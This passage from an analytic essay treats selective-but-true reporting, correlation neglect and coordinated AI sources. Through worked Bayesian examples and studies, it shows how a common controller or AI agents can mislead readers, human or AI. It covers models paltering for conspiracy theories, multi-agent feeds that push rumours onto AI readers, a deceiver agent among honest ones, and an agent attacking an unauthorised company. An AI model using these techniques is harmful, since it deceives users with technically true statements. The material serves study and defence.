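Now suppose that she sees only the assistant's five studies and treats them as a random draw from the literature. Nothing cancels them:

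$$1.5^{5} \approx 7.59$$

Her probability rises to 7.59/8.59, or about 88%. She has applied the rule correctly to five accurate reports, but she is wrong about how they reached her.

If she knows that the assistant describes five studies that found harm whenever it can find five, the reports tell her only that at least five such studies exist. When each study finds harm with probability $p$, the probability of at least five among twenty is

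$$\sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{20-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ of the studies find harm. The sum is 0.9997 for $p = 0.6$ and 0.9490 for $p = 0.4$. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9997/0.9490, or about 1.05, which raises her probability that the additive is harmful from 50% to about 51%. The assistant could almost certainly have found five such studies whether or not the additive was harmful, so finding them is very weak evidence of harm.

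At 51% she is no longer misled, but she is still far from the 16% that the full evidence supports, because discounting what the assistant told her does not give her the information it left out.

The correct discount also depends on facts that a reader rarely has. If only six studies existed, five reports of harm would be strong evidence even from a speaker who was looking for them, and the same calculation would give a probability of about 85%. If there were twenty studies and the assistant reported every one that found harm, five reports would mean that the other fifteen had found none, and her probability should fall below 2%.

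She doesn't have to be sure that the assistant is selecting, however. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is and a 90% chance that it drew five studies at random. Five alarming studies in a row are unlikely from a random draw, with a probability of about 0.078 if the additive is harmful and 0.010 if it is not. Combining the two possibilities gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9997 + 0.9 \times 0.078}{0.1 \times 0.9490 + 0.9 \times 0.010} \approx 1.63$$

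and a probability of about 62% instead of 88%. A little suspicion goes a long way because a one-sided set of reports is itself a sign of selection. A careful deceiver could hide this sign by including one reassuring study, or by dividing the five among several speakers, each of whom then makes a single unremarkable report.

### A propagandist who shares only real results

The woman consults the assistant once, but selection can continue for as long as scientists are studying a question. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates this with a model based on the American tobacco industry's response to evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising favourable research. Some of the research the industry supported was sound. The industry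 funded Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, because a second cause of the disease drew attention away from cigarettes.

In the model, scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, but they know only that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, the scientists who favour the new treatment try it a fixed number of times and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. All the scientists then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

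Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment, listen to some of the scientists, and revise their beliefs by the same rule the scientists use. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly. The propagandist does not make up results or influence the scientists.

For many settings of the model, the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and left out the runs in which the scientists reached the wrong conclusion, at most a tenth of the total. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs were highly accurate over a wide range of settings.

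The propagandist needs studies that point the wrong way by chance, and small studies do so more often. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, the treatment will succeed in fewer than half the patients in about 26% of studies. If twenty scientists each run one study per round, the propagandist will have about five such studies to share every round. With 100 patients per study, the proportion falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Such studies are also rarer when the difference between the treatments is bigger.

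Policymakers do better if they listen to more of the scientists. But if each policymaker still listens to the same number, adding scientists to the field often leaves policymakers worse off, because the additional studies reach them only through the propagandist.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war:

$$B_{t+1} = Y_P \times Y_S \times B_t$$

Here $B_t$ is a policymaker's confidence in the better treatment after round $t$. $Y_S$ is the average effect of the scientists and is always above 1, while $Y_P$ is the average effect of the propagandist and is always below 1. When their product is below 1, each further round of research makes the policymaker less confident in the better treatment, on average. A long scientific debate then helps the propagandist, although earlier work with similar models found that slower agreement often helps the scientists reach the truth.

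Selection can distort beliefs even when nobody intends it to. In another version, the policymakers got all their information from a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. They still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. For many settings, they also did worse than when the journalist reported two randomly chosen results.

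The pattern stayed the same when the researchers prevented policymakers from counting a study twice if they heard about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. The propagandist had less influence in this case, especially on policymakers who listened to many scientists.

A more serious limitation is that the policymakers, whom the paper describes as rational, always treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. This is the same mistake that took the woman to 88%. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could allow for filtered evidence, but leave the effect to later work. Their simulation therefore shows how badly selection can mislead trusting readers, and real readers may be less trusting.

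### An AI model with instructions to be accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how far an AI model can mislead people when it has to argue accurately. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated it again. An automated fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments classified 91% as false and 2% as true.

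The second and third experiments used the same standard version of GPT-4o. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in the second experiment, but in the third they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade.

| GPT-4o arguing for the conspiracy theory | Allowed to invent evidence | Told to use only accurate arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in belief, in points | 11.9 | 4.55 |
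| Share of claims rated explicitly false | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Average accuracy rating of claims, out of 100 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Conversations in which the model did argue for the theory | 97% | 85.2% |

The experiments had 814 and 818 participants, divided between arguments for and against conspiracy theories. The accuracy instruction hardly affected the model's ability to argue against the theories. Its arguments lowered belief by 12.9 points without the instruction and 11.0 points with it.

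Rules about truthfulness may help a great deal. A short addition to the model's instructions removed more than 60% of the misleading effect, and it only slightly weakened the model's effect when it was arguing for the truth. In some conversations, the model started giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it failed to argue for the theory, belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

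The fourth experiment suggests that developers can build in something similar. Four newer models had permission to invent evidence. When told to argue for the conspiracy, GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as instructed and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

The result can also be read as showing that much of the misleading effect survives. In the conversations where the accuracy-constrained model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it could invent evidence, or between 7 and 8 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, but by their figures these account for closer to half of it. They describe what remains as paltering, meaning that the model emphasised suggestive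 facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. Like Hu and colleagues, they distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion.

The researchers also looked at the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of the first three experiments. When standard GPT-4o could invent evidence, its most accurate conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all its conversations. This suggests that the false claims did not account for most of the persuasion. But the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and some conspiracy theories may have more true and suggestive material for a model to use.

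Some false claims remained, so the 4.55 points do not cleanly measure what true statements can do. The model made about twelve checkable claims relevant to the theory per conversation, and 5.9% of them were rated false, which is about seven false claims in every ten conversations. Another AI model, Perplexity's Sonar, searched the web and scored each claim from 0 to 100, and only scores below 40 counted as explicitly false. Earlier work found that Sonar's verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, but it might be inconsistent in scoring claims that are accurate and lack context.

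The comparison between the two experiments also has weaknesses. Costello and colleagues did not preregister the third experiment, and they label its results exploratory. They recruited its participants separately, and those participants were on average about eleven years younger than the people in the second experiment. Age did not reliably predict how much people changed their minds, so the age difference probably explains little of the fall from 11.9 to 4.55.

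Both readings fit the evidence because the instruction reduced the number of false claims and also made the model less likely to argue for a false conclusion. The second effect depends on the model having information about what the full evidence supports. GPT-4o's training data probably included most of these conspiracy theories and their rebuttals. But an assistant that is given five real studies of an obscure additive and asked to summarise them accurately may have no information about twelve others that found no harm. It could follow the instruction perfectly and still leave the woman at 88%.

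## What several apparently independent sources add

If one assistant describes five studies that found harm, the woman can ask what it left out, but if five assistants describe one each, no single answer gives her a reason to ask, because an honest assistant might well report one alarming study. Since the assistants come from five companies, the studies look like five random draws from the literature, and she does not allow for the possibility that someone selected them. Her probability that the additive is harmful rises to 88%, while a reader who knew the studies had been selected would put it at about 51%.

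Her reasoning would be sound if the assistants were independent. Five assistants that each picked a study at random would give her enough evidence to justify 88%, which is a good reason to consult several sources.

### How dividing the studies lowers suspicion

Suppose the woman starts with a 10% suspicion that an assistant picks alarming studies on purpose. If that assistant describes five alarming studies, Bayes' rule raises her suspicion to 71%, because a random draw rarely produces five in a row. If it describes only one, her suspicion rises to 18%.

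This difference affects what she believes about the additive. With a 10% suspicion of a single assistant, five alarming studies take her to 62%. With a separate 10% suspicion of each of five assistants, every report has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.64}{0.46} \approx 1.39$$

because a selecting assistant can almost always find an alarming study, while a random draw turns one up with a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. Five such reports multiply the odds by about 5.2, and her probability reaches 84%. She is as suspicious as before, but her suspicion now takes only four points off the 88%.

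If she suspects with 10% probability that one controller directs all five assistants, her estimate returns to 62%, because the five would then count as one speaker. Dividing the studies among several assistants therefore adds no evidence. It misleads a reader who considers whether each speaker is biased but not whether they share a controller.

### Five reports of one study

The five assistants might also paraphrase the same study. The woman then has one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and her probability should be 60%. If she multiplies five ratios of 1.5, she gets 88% again. Even 60% is too high if a controller chose the study because it was alarming. The twenty studies were almost certain to include at least one alarming one, so she should stay at about 50%.

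Multiplying the ratios is correct only when the reports are conditionally independent. This means that, for a reader who already knew whether the additive was harmful, one report would give no further clue to what the next would contain. For reports $r_1$ to $r_5$, the condition is

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_5 \mid \text{harmful}) = P(r_1 \mid \text{harmful}) \times \dots \times P(r_5 \mid \text{harmful})$$

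and the same has to hold if the additive is harmless. Five paraphrases of one study fail the test badly, because the first report determines the other four. Correlation neglect is the mistake of applying the product anyway.

Some overlap is normal among honest assistants. If five of them each pick one of twenty studies at random, at least two will pick the same study about 42% of the time. If the assistants name their sources, a reader can correct for this by counting each study once. That doesn't help if a controller gives each of the five assistants a different alarming study.

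### How people handle reports that share a source

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this correction when they know exactly how the reports overlap. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more money for more accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Since they knew A's estimate, they could work out the other three, so both groups had the same information.

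In one task the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The participants who saw the averages received 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The best answer for both groups was the mean of the original estimates, 7.75. A participant who averaged the four messages would answer 9.88, because A's estimate would count for 62.5% of the answer instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the group that saw the original estimates and 9.1 in the group that saw the averages.

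The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction of double counting. In the baseline experiment, with 94 participants, the group that saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. In another experiment with 94 people, tripling the stakes made people take longer but did not reduce the error.

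Enke and Zimmermann expressed each participant's error on a scale where 0 means a full correction for the overlap and 1 means none. In the baseline experiment, the median was 0.68 among participants shown the averages and 0.05 among those shown the original estimates. The scores clustered around 0 and 1, so most people corrected for the overlap either almost fully or hardly at all. Those with better school grades and higher scores on an intelligence test tended to make smaller errors.

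The error also depended on how many messages people received. With only two computers and a single average, the median fell to 0.00, although this version was very easy because the average was itself the best answer. When the researchers gave people four messages built from the same two estimates, the median rose to 0.25, even though one of the messages was still the best answer. The extra messages added no information and made people worse at noticing the overlap. A group of agents can easily produce such messages.

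Drawing attention to the overlap helped. In another version, participants alternated between original estimates and averages, which made the difference between them obvious, and the average error fell by 0.25 on the same scale. A hint to think carefully about how the averages were produced had a similar effect. Most people could do the arithmetic but had not realised they needed to.

The woman is in a harder position than these participants. They had a diagram of how the messages arose and had to pass a test on it, but nobody has told her that the five assistants share a source. If she doesn't know about the overlap, her mistake comes from ignorance rather than correlation neglect, and a reminder to allow for a known overlap would not help.

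The computers' messages in the experiment were also honest. A's estimate was as likely to be too high as too low, so double counting it made people's answers vary more without pushing them in one direction on average. A deceiver who controls the common source can choose which way to push the answers.

### What a controller can do with many sources

*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) works out how far a deceiver could exploit this mistake. In its model, a sender controls several signals, which here could be the assistants' reports, and chooses in advance how they will vary together. The reader knows how accurate each signal is, and her only mistake is to treat the signals as conditionally independent.

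The main theorem is that, with enough signals, the sender can make her believe almost anything:

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} P\big(\,|\mu_m - \rho_\omega| < \varepsilon \;\big|\; \omega\big) = 1$$

Here $\omega$ is the true state of the world, $\rho_\omega$ is the belief that the sender wants her to hold in that state, and $\mu_m$ is the belief she forms after $m$ signals. For any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that her belief is within $\varepsilon$ of the target approaches 1 as the number of signals grows. The sender can choose a different target for each state, so it can make her believe the opposite of the truth whether the additive is harmful or harmless.

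The worked example in the paper uses ten signals that are each right 60% of the time, the same strength as the studies of the additive. Suppose the additive is harmless and the sender wants the woman to give harm a probability of at least two thirds. Each signal has to report harm wrongly 40% of the time, because she knows its accuracy. The sender arranges for exactly six of the ten to report harm two thirds of the time, and for none to report it the rest of the time. Each signal is then wrong 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of the time, as she expects. When she sees six reports of harm and four of no harm, four of each cancel, leaving two reports of harm. She calculates odds of 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the signals were independent, exactly six would be wrong only about 11% of the time.

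The sender has taken errors that should have fallen at random and packed them into the occasions where they change her mind:

$$\text{share of occasions on which she is fooled} = \frac{\text{how often each signal is wrong}}{\text{share of signals that must be wrong at once}} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A sender that wants to fool her in both states can succeed only a third of the time with one signal, but half the time with three. More signals help because even a small majority of weak signals looks convincing when there are many of them. The sender can therefore use signals that are wrong almost half the time, and it needs barely more than half of them to be wrong at once, so its success rate approaches 100% as the number of signals grows. By the same construction, a hundred signals that are each right only 53% of the time would fool her about 89% of the time.

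In this example, four of the ten signals are correct every time she is fooled. If all ten always agreed, the sender could not fool her more than half the time in both states, because even a slightly useful signal must point to harm more often when there is harm than when there is none. An investigator who looks for groups of agents that always agree could therefore miss the most effective arrangement.

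A company that wants the additive off the market has a simpler aim, since it wants the woman to believe in harm whether or not there is any. For this, Levy and colleagues show that repetition is enough. Suppose she starts with a probability $p$ that the additive is harmful and will stop buying it once that reaches 50%. The company sends one signal through $m$ assistants. The signal always reports harm if there is harm. If there is none, the company can have it report harm with probability

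$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/m}$$

and still bring her to 50% each time it does. If she starts at 10%, this is 11% with one assistant, 64% with five and 80% with ten. Repetition lets the company use a much less informative signal, and a less informative signal can raise the alarm more often when there is nothing wrong.

An earlier working paper by Levy and colleagues applies the idea to an owner of several news outlets whose readers judge each outlet correctly. The owner does best by having the outlets carry good news at different times and bad news at the same time. Each outlet still reports as much bad news as its readers expect, but the bad news falls on fewer occasions. Such an owner is a common controller, and its power grows with the number of outlets.

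Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, in which the sender can commit to a plan, can use as many signals as it likes, and faces a reader who suspects no correlation. They leave the case of readers who suspect some correlation to other work. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, some people ignored correlation almost completely and others hardly at all, so the theorem fits some readers much better than others. Few people would consult a hundred assistants about a food additive, but an AI system searching on a person's behalf could read a hundred pages in a few minutes.

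### Competing and colluding sources

A controller has this power because none of the signals weakens the effect of the others. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties reveals all the relevant information when they can report selectively but the reader can verify what they report.

They found that a well-informed and sophisticated reader may not need competition. Suppose the woman knows that there are twenty studies, that the assistants want to alarm her, and that they could describe every study if they wished. She can assume that any study they leave out found no harm. If they describe only five, her probability falls below 2%. The assistants do better to describe all eight alarming studies, but this only brings her probability to 16%, the same as if she had seen all the evidence, so they gain nothing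 by colluding. However, she needs to know how many studies exist and what the assistants want, and few readers know either.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for a reader without this knowledge, though it can work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the additive's manufacturer ran one assistant and a rival manufacturer ran another, the first would describe the twelve reassuring studies and the second the eight alarming ones. The woman could take both at face value and still reach 16%. But if five companies all gained attention by alarming their users, they could compete fiercely and still all leave out the same twelve studies.

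Economists have also studied senders that decide what to investigate as well as what to report. In these models, competing senders are certain to reveal at least as much as colluding ones, whatever they want, only if each can supply on its own any information the others leave out. Assistants that use the same search engine may not meet this condition. If the engine returns only alarming studies, an assistant can't mention the other twelve, even if it would gain by doing so. Competition can even reduce what senders reveal when each can run only its own separate experiment.

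Other results are more encouraging. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals that compete for a customer by disclosing information about their own proposals. They disclose more as their number grows, and disclose everything in the limit. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) considers a reader who looks at what several senders offer and then deals with only one. If the senders are even slightly uncertain about one another's preferences, the reader gets the whole benefit of the information. In both models, the senders compete for the reader's business, as AI companies compete for users. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment, based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model of persuasion, in which two competing senders revealed more in total than one sender did alone.

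Competition may not protect a reader who treats correlated sources as independent. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, a 2021 paper by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, models rival political campaigns that target voters who make this mistake. The voters understand how informative each campaign is by itself, but the campaigners can still manipulate them, and competition between campaigners increases polarisation.

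These results don't contradict one another because they answer different questions. Competition between the assistants makes it more likely that one of them will mention the twelve studies. But the woman still has to correctly combine what she hears, and competition doesn't make her better at that.

### What one honest dissenter changes

Suppose four of the five assistants collude and each describes a different alarming study. The fifth is honest. If the woman takes every report at face value and counts each study once, her belief depends on what the fifth assistant tells her:

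| The fifth assistant describes | Her probability that the additive is harmful |
|---|---|
| Another study that found harm | 88% |
| One study that found no harm | 77% |
| The twelve studies that found no harm, without mentioning the eight | 4% |
| All twenty studies | 16% |

An honest assistant that picks one study at random might pick an alarming one and unknowingly help the colluders. Even if it picks a reassuring study, that cancels only one alarming study, so a larger group of colluders can outweigh it. If eight colluders each describe a different alarming study, one reassuring study would still leave her at 94%.

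An assistant that describes all twenty studies brings her estimate down to 16% however many colluders there are, because it has already counted their studies. The colluders can't deny what it reports without saying something false. They could still weaken it with true remarks, for example that a manufacturer paid for some of the twelve. An assistant that describes only the twelve leaves her too confident that the additive is safe, so a source isn't reliable just because it opposes the colluders.

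If each of five independent assistants has a 10% chance of describing all the evidence, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so. If the five are copies of one model with the same search results, the chance may stay at 10%.

### The cost of suspecting everyone

Suspecting coordination doesn't fully protect a rational reader, because she can't discount what colluding assistants tell her without also discounting honest assistants that give the same answers. *Strategic Argumentation* models a similar problem with a single adviser, such as a doctor recommending a treatment. The adviser may be honest or have an agenda, and can choose which facts to present but can't lie.

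Suppose the additive is harmful, and five honest, independent assistants each find a study that shows it. The woman ought to put the probability of harm at 88%. If she thought beforehand there was a 10% chance the assistants had a common controller, her estimate reaches only 62%. If she thought the chance was 50%, it rises by only three points, to 53%.

Beyond a certain point, further warnings can make her less confident, because each one is evidence that someone arranged the answers as well as evidence of harm. With the 10% suspicion, her confidence is 58% after one alarming report, 65% after three and 62% after five.

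She could respond by trusting groups that disagree a little. If she assumes that a controller would always make the assistants unanimous, then four alarming reports and one reassuring report can't come from a controller, and her estimate rises to 77%, compared with 62% when all five agree. A controller who knew this would have one assistant describe a reassuring study, much as the sender in Levy and colleagues' example leaves four of the ten signals correct. Once she expects that, she has to discount mixed reports too, even when the assistants are honest.

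She could also ignore all the assistants, but this can make her less accurate. Suppose she starts out thinking the additive is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If she ignores the assistants, she will be right half the time. If they are honest and independent and she follows the majority, she will be right 68% of the time. Now suppose the assistants sometimes coordinate, and always steer her to the wrong answer when they do. If she follows the majority, she will still be right more than half the time as long as the chance of coordination is below about 27%. At a 10% chance, she will be right 61% of the time, which is 11 percentage points more than if she ignored them.

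If the coordinated group instead reports harm whatever the truth, following it makes her right half the time. That is no worse than ignoring it, so refusing to listen never improves her accuracy. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If giving up a harmless additive were much worse than eating a harmful one, she would have more reason to ignore the assistants.

Blanket suspicion is therefore a wasteful defence when coordination is rare. She would lose less by asking each assistant how many studies exist and how many of them found harm. An assistant that knows about the twelve and makes only true statements would then have to mention them or decline to answer, and a refusal is easier to notice than an omission. But an honest assistant whose search returned only alarming studies could still leave out the twelve, because it would not know they exist.

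## Experiments in which AI systems were the readers

The calculations about the woman assume that she follows Bayes' rule, but real readers may be easier or harder to mislead. In the closest known test of the scenario, Hu and colleagues used language models as the readers. Their January paper and its follow-up give identical acceptance rates for every model and news event, so they describe the same experiment and don't confirm each other independently.

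### Feeds built around a rumour

The experiment used Twitter posts about six news events from 2014 and 2015: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney café siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view. Other researchers had already labelled the discussions as true, false, unverified or non-rumour. Hu and colleagues used 4,950 posts labelled true or non-rumour as source material and 1,090 false or unverified rumours as target claims.

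Three AI agents produced a feed for each target claim. The first drafted a narrative from the true posts, and the second broke it into short posts and arranged them. The third checked the facts against the original posts, judged how strongly the result suggested the target claim, and asked for revisions. None of them could present the target claim as an established fact. Simulated accounts with different names then published the posts. All three agents were copies of GPT-4.1-mini pursuing one goal that the researchers had set, so they coordinated through a common controller.

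Each reader was another language model, playing an analyst who follows the news for a user. It first read the feed without knowing the target claim and reported what it thought had happened and how confident it was. The researchers then showed it the target claim and asked for a verdict. Fourteen models served as readers, and each judged every claim in five runs.

One target claim was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The posts accurately placed him near the building when the attack began and later reported his death. A reader concluded that he had died first, although the attackers had already killed journalists inside the building. Hu and colleagues call this mistake "narrative overfitting", in which the reader infers a link between true fragments and then treats it as established.

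They compare it with an incident that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in September 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, a Claude agent concluded that a real company was part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's and its systems could be reached from the exercise network. Both observations were correct, but neither showed that anyone had authorised an attack on the company.

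### How often the readers accepted the rumours

Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Proprietary models, which companies offer only as a service, accepted 74.4% of them on average, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, accepted about 70%.

| Reading model | Rumours accepted, all events | Lowest and highest rate for one event |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | 68.5% to 98.8% |
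| GPT-4.1-nano | 85.5% | 70.0% to 94.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1% | 66.7% to 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 79.2% | 66.0% to 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 56.4% to 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 76.8% | 36.7% to 88.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% | 61.8% to 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 20.0% to 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.9% | 53.9% to 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 71.6% | 61.1% to 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 36.7% to 82.4% |
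| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 16.7% to 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4% | 31.0% to 64.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 42.4% | 16.7% to 63.6% |

GPT-4.1-mini also built the feeds, and they worked about as well on other companies' models as on models from its own family. An attacker would therefore not need to know which model a person's assistant uses.

The January paper concludes that stronger reasoning makes readers more susceptible. The DeepSeek models in the table, trained to reason step by step, accepted more rumours than Qwen models of the same size. Instructing two models to reason step by step also raised their acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours by about 3 and 7 points, but these differences are small and come from a single event. The proprietary models show the opposite pattern. The largest GPT-4.1 model accepted the fewest rumours in its family, and each new version of Claude Haiku accepted fewer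 than the last.

The most recent of the fourteen models is Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Three versions of one model are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that newer models would accept 70% of such rumours.

In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs ended with the reader accepting the rumour after reporting a confidence of 0.8 or more. The confidence figure comes from the reader's first report, which it wrote before it saw the target claim and which may have been about something else.

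### What the acceptance rates measure

The rates probably rest on far fewer than 1,090 rumours. The January paper lists 126 target claims for the Putin event, which at five runs each would give 630 verdicts per model. But ten of the fourteen models have acceptance rates for this event that are multiples of one thirtieth, such as 20.0%, 36.7% and 66.7%. Six claims with five runs would produce such rates. Allowing for a few missing answers, the rates for the other events fit 35, 33, 40, 33 and 11 claims. With the six Putin claims, the total is 158, which is also the size of a set of "deduplicated" rumours that Hu and colleagues use elsewhere in the follow-up paper.

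If the rates come from 158 rumours, each model's overall figure could be off by about 7 percentage points. Most models would still have accepted most rumours, but small differences between models could be due to chance.

Accepting a rumour was also not always a factual mistake, because nobody had confirmed or refuted some of the target claims. One example in the January paper, marked there as contrary to the truth, is the claim that the Ottawa gunman was a convert to Islam. Later accounts of the attack described him as a convert. The follow-up paper's definition does not require the claim to be false. The published rates therefore measure how often the readers accepted unsupported claims, not how often they came to believe something false.

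In some cases the readers had little to infer. The draft for the Ottawa claim said that reports had mentioned a conversion, which nearly states the claim. A classifier that Hu and colleagues used for a different purpose found that 6.3% of the feeds contained a post directly establishing the target claim. That is too few feeds to explain the result, but the classifier would not have counted posts that only came close.

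Some readers may already have held the belief, and the rates include any who did. The events were famous, so the models' training data probably covered them. When shown only the target claims, GPT-4.1-mini recognised the event in 44.5% of cases. Prior knowledge could also have lowered the rates by helping a model reject a rumour that journalists had since refuted. Readers accepted fewer rumours when the researchers substituted fictional names and generated new feeds. But the new feeds differed in more than the names, so this result does not show how much familiarity contributed.

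The form of the question may also have raised the acceptance rates. The readers first wrote a free report, but the acceptance rate counts only their verdict on a claim the researchers then presented, so a reader that had never thought of the claim could still accept it. According to the follow-up paper, the standard question offered only "true" and "false", with no "uncertain" option. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question suggests would do badly on this test even with an ordinary feed. The 14-model comparison included no true claims, so it did not test whether the readers could tell true claims from false ones. Hu and colleagues added 80 true claims only later in the work, to test a monitor.

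The result still matters. A user who asks an assistant whether Merabet was the first victim is also asking for a verdict on a claim, and an assistant that answers yes will mislead the user whatever caused the answer. The experiment is good evidence that many small and mid-sized models endorse claims that the posts they were shown do not establish, but weaker evidence about how much of that endorsement the coordinated feed caused.

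### Three agents against one, and several accounts against one

Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see how much each contributed. The full procedure led the reader to accept 77.0% of the Charlie Hebdo rumours. The rate fell to 63.5% without the third agent's feedback and to 69.7% without the agent that arranged the posts. It was 26.8% when a single agent did everything in response to one prompt.

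The January paper attributes the 50-point drop to the loss of specialised roles working together. But the single agent also had a different prompt and produced its feed in one attempt, while the team needed about three rounds of drafting and review for the account and another three for the posts. The team therefore called the model around a dozen times instead of once. A single agent that had revised its own work a dozen times might have done nearly as well. The follow-up paper acknowledges that these comparisons measure whole procedures and not the effect of removing one role.

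The comparison also covers only one event. Its figures for the full procedure match those of DeepSeek-R1-14B, which suggests that this model was the only reader. If the event contributed 35 rumours, a 50-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the 7.3-point effect of removing the arranging agent could easily be chance.

For the woman with five assistants, the number of sources she sees matters more than the number of agents involved. Neither paper varied the number of accounts that published the posts. Hu and colleagues did vary the number of posts. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, acceptance was highest with 11 to 15 posts and lower with 16 to 20. The feeds in each group also differed in content, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of posts.

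The experiment therefore does not test whether true statements are more misleading when they are spread over several sources. Testing that would require showing readers the same posts under one name and under several. The readers may have ignored the account names. If so, the apparent independence of the sources had no effect, and the readers would have accepted the same rumours from a single account.

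### Five readers of the same feed

Hu and colleagues tested whether a person could protect herself by consulting several AI readers and trusting the majority. They had five runs of the same model vote on each rumour. The majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family.

Voting corrects mistakes when each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. Neither condition held. Individual models accepted roughly 65% to 77% of the rumours, averaged by family. If their mistakes had been independent, majorities of five would have accepted about 76% to 92%, because a vote amplifies whatever most voters tend to do. The actual majorities accepted rumours at rates close to the individual ones, as expected if the five readers mostly succeed or fail together, depending on the feed.

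The readers' agreement is some indication of how persuasive the feed is, but it adds no evidence about the event. Five readers who all conclude that Merabet died first have seen the same seven or so posts, and none knows anything about the order of the deaths that the others don't. A person who received only their five reports would be in the same position as the woman who read five paraphrases of one study.

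In the second version, an AI judge saw the feed and the five reports, including the readers' reasons and confidence. It still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours as an ordinary reader, so it was a poor choice for catching this kind of error. It also had no information from outside the feed.

Hu and colleagues also warn that when a reader sincerely reports a false conclusion, it gives reasons for it, and so may be more convincing than the original posts. The January paper predicts that a conclusion endorsed by several readers will earn more trust than the posts alone, and that the false claim will therefore become more credible as it spreads. The experiment gives little support to this prediction. The judge accepted fewer rumours with the reports than the same model did without them, though the two tasks were not identical.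 The researchers also stopped after one step, so no reader saw a claim that had passed through several others.

### One deceiver among honest agents

In *When Truth Is Distributed* (August 2026), Yan, Yue and colleagues followed an error through several steps. They gave groups of five AI agents a puzzle about an object that characters in a story move from place to place. Each agent had seen only some of the moves, but together the agents had seen enough to work out where the object ended up. The agents exchanged testimony, discussed it in three public rounds, and voted.

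The researchers ran 120 stories with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, once with five honest agents and once with one of the five acting as a deceiver. The deceiver was one of the two agents that had seen the final move, and the researchers did not count its vote. A majority of the other four found the right location in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the runs with a deceiver. When the groups failed because of the deceiver, about half agreed on the false location and the rest reached no agreement.

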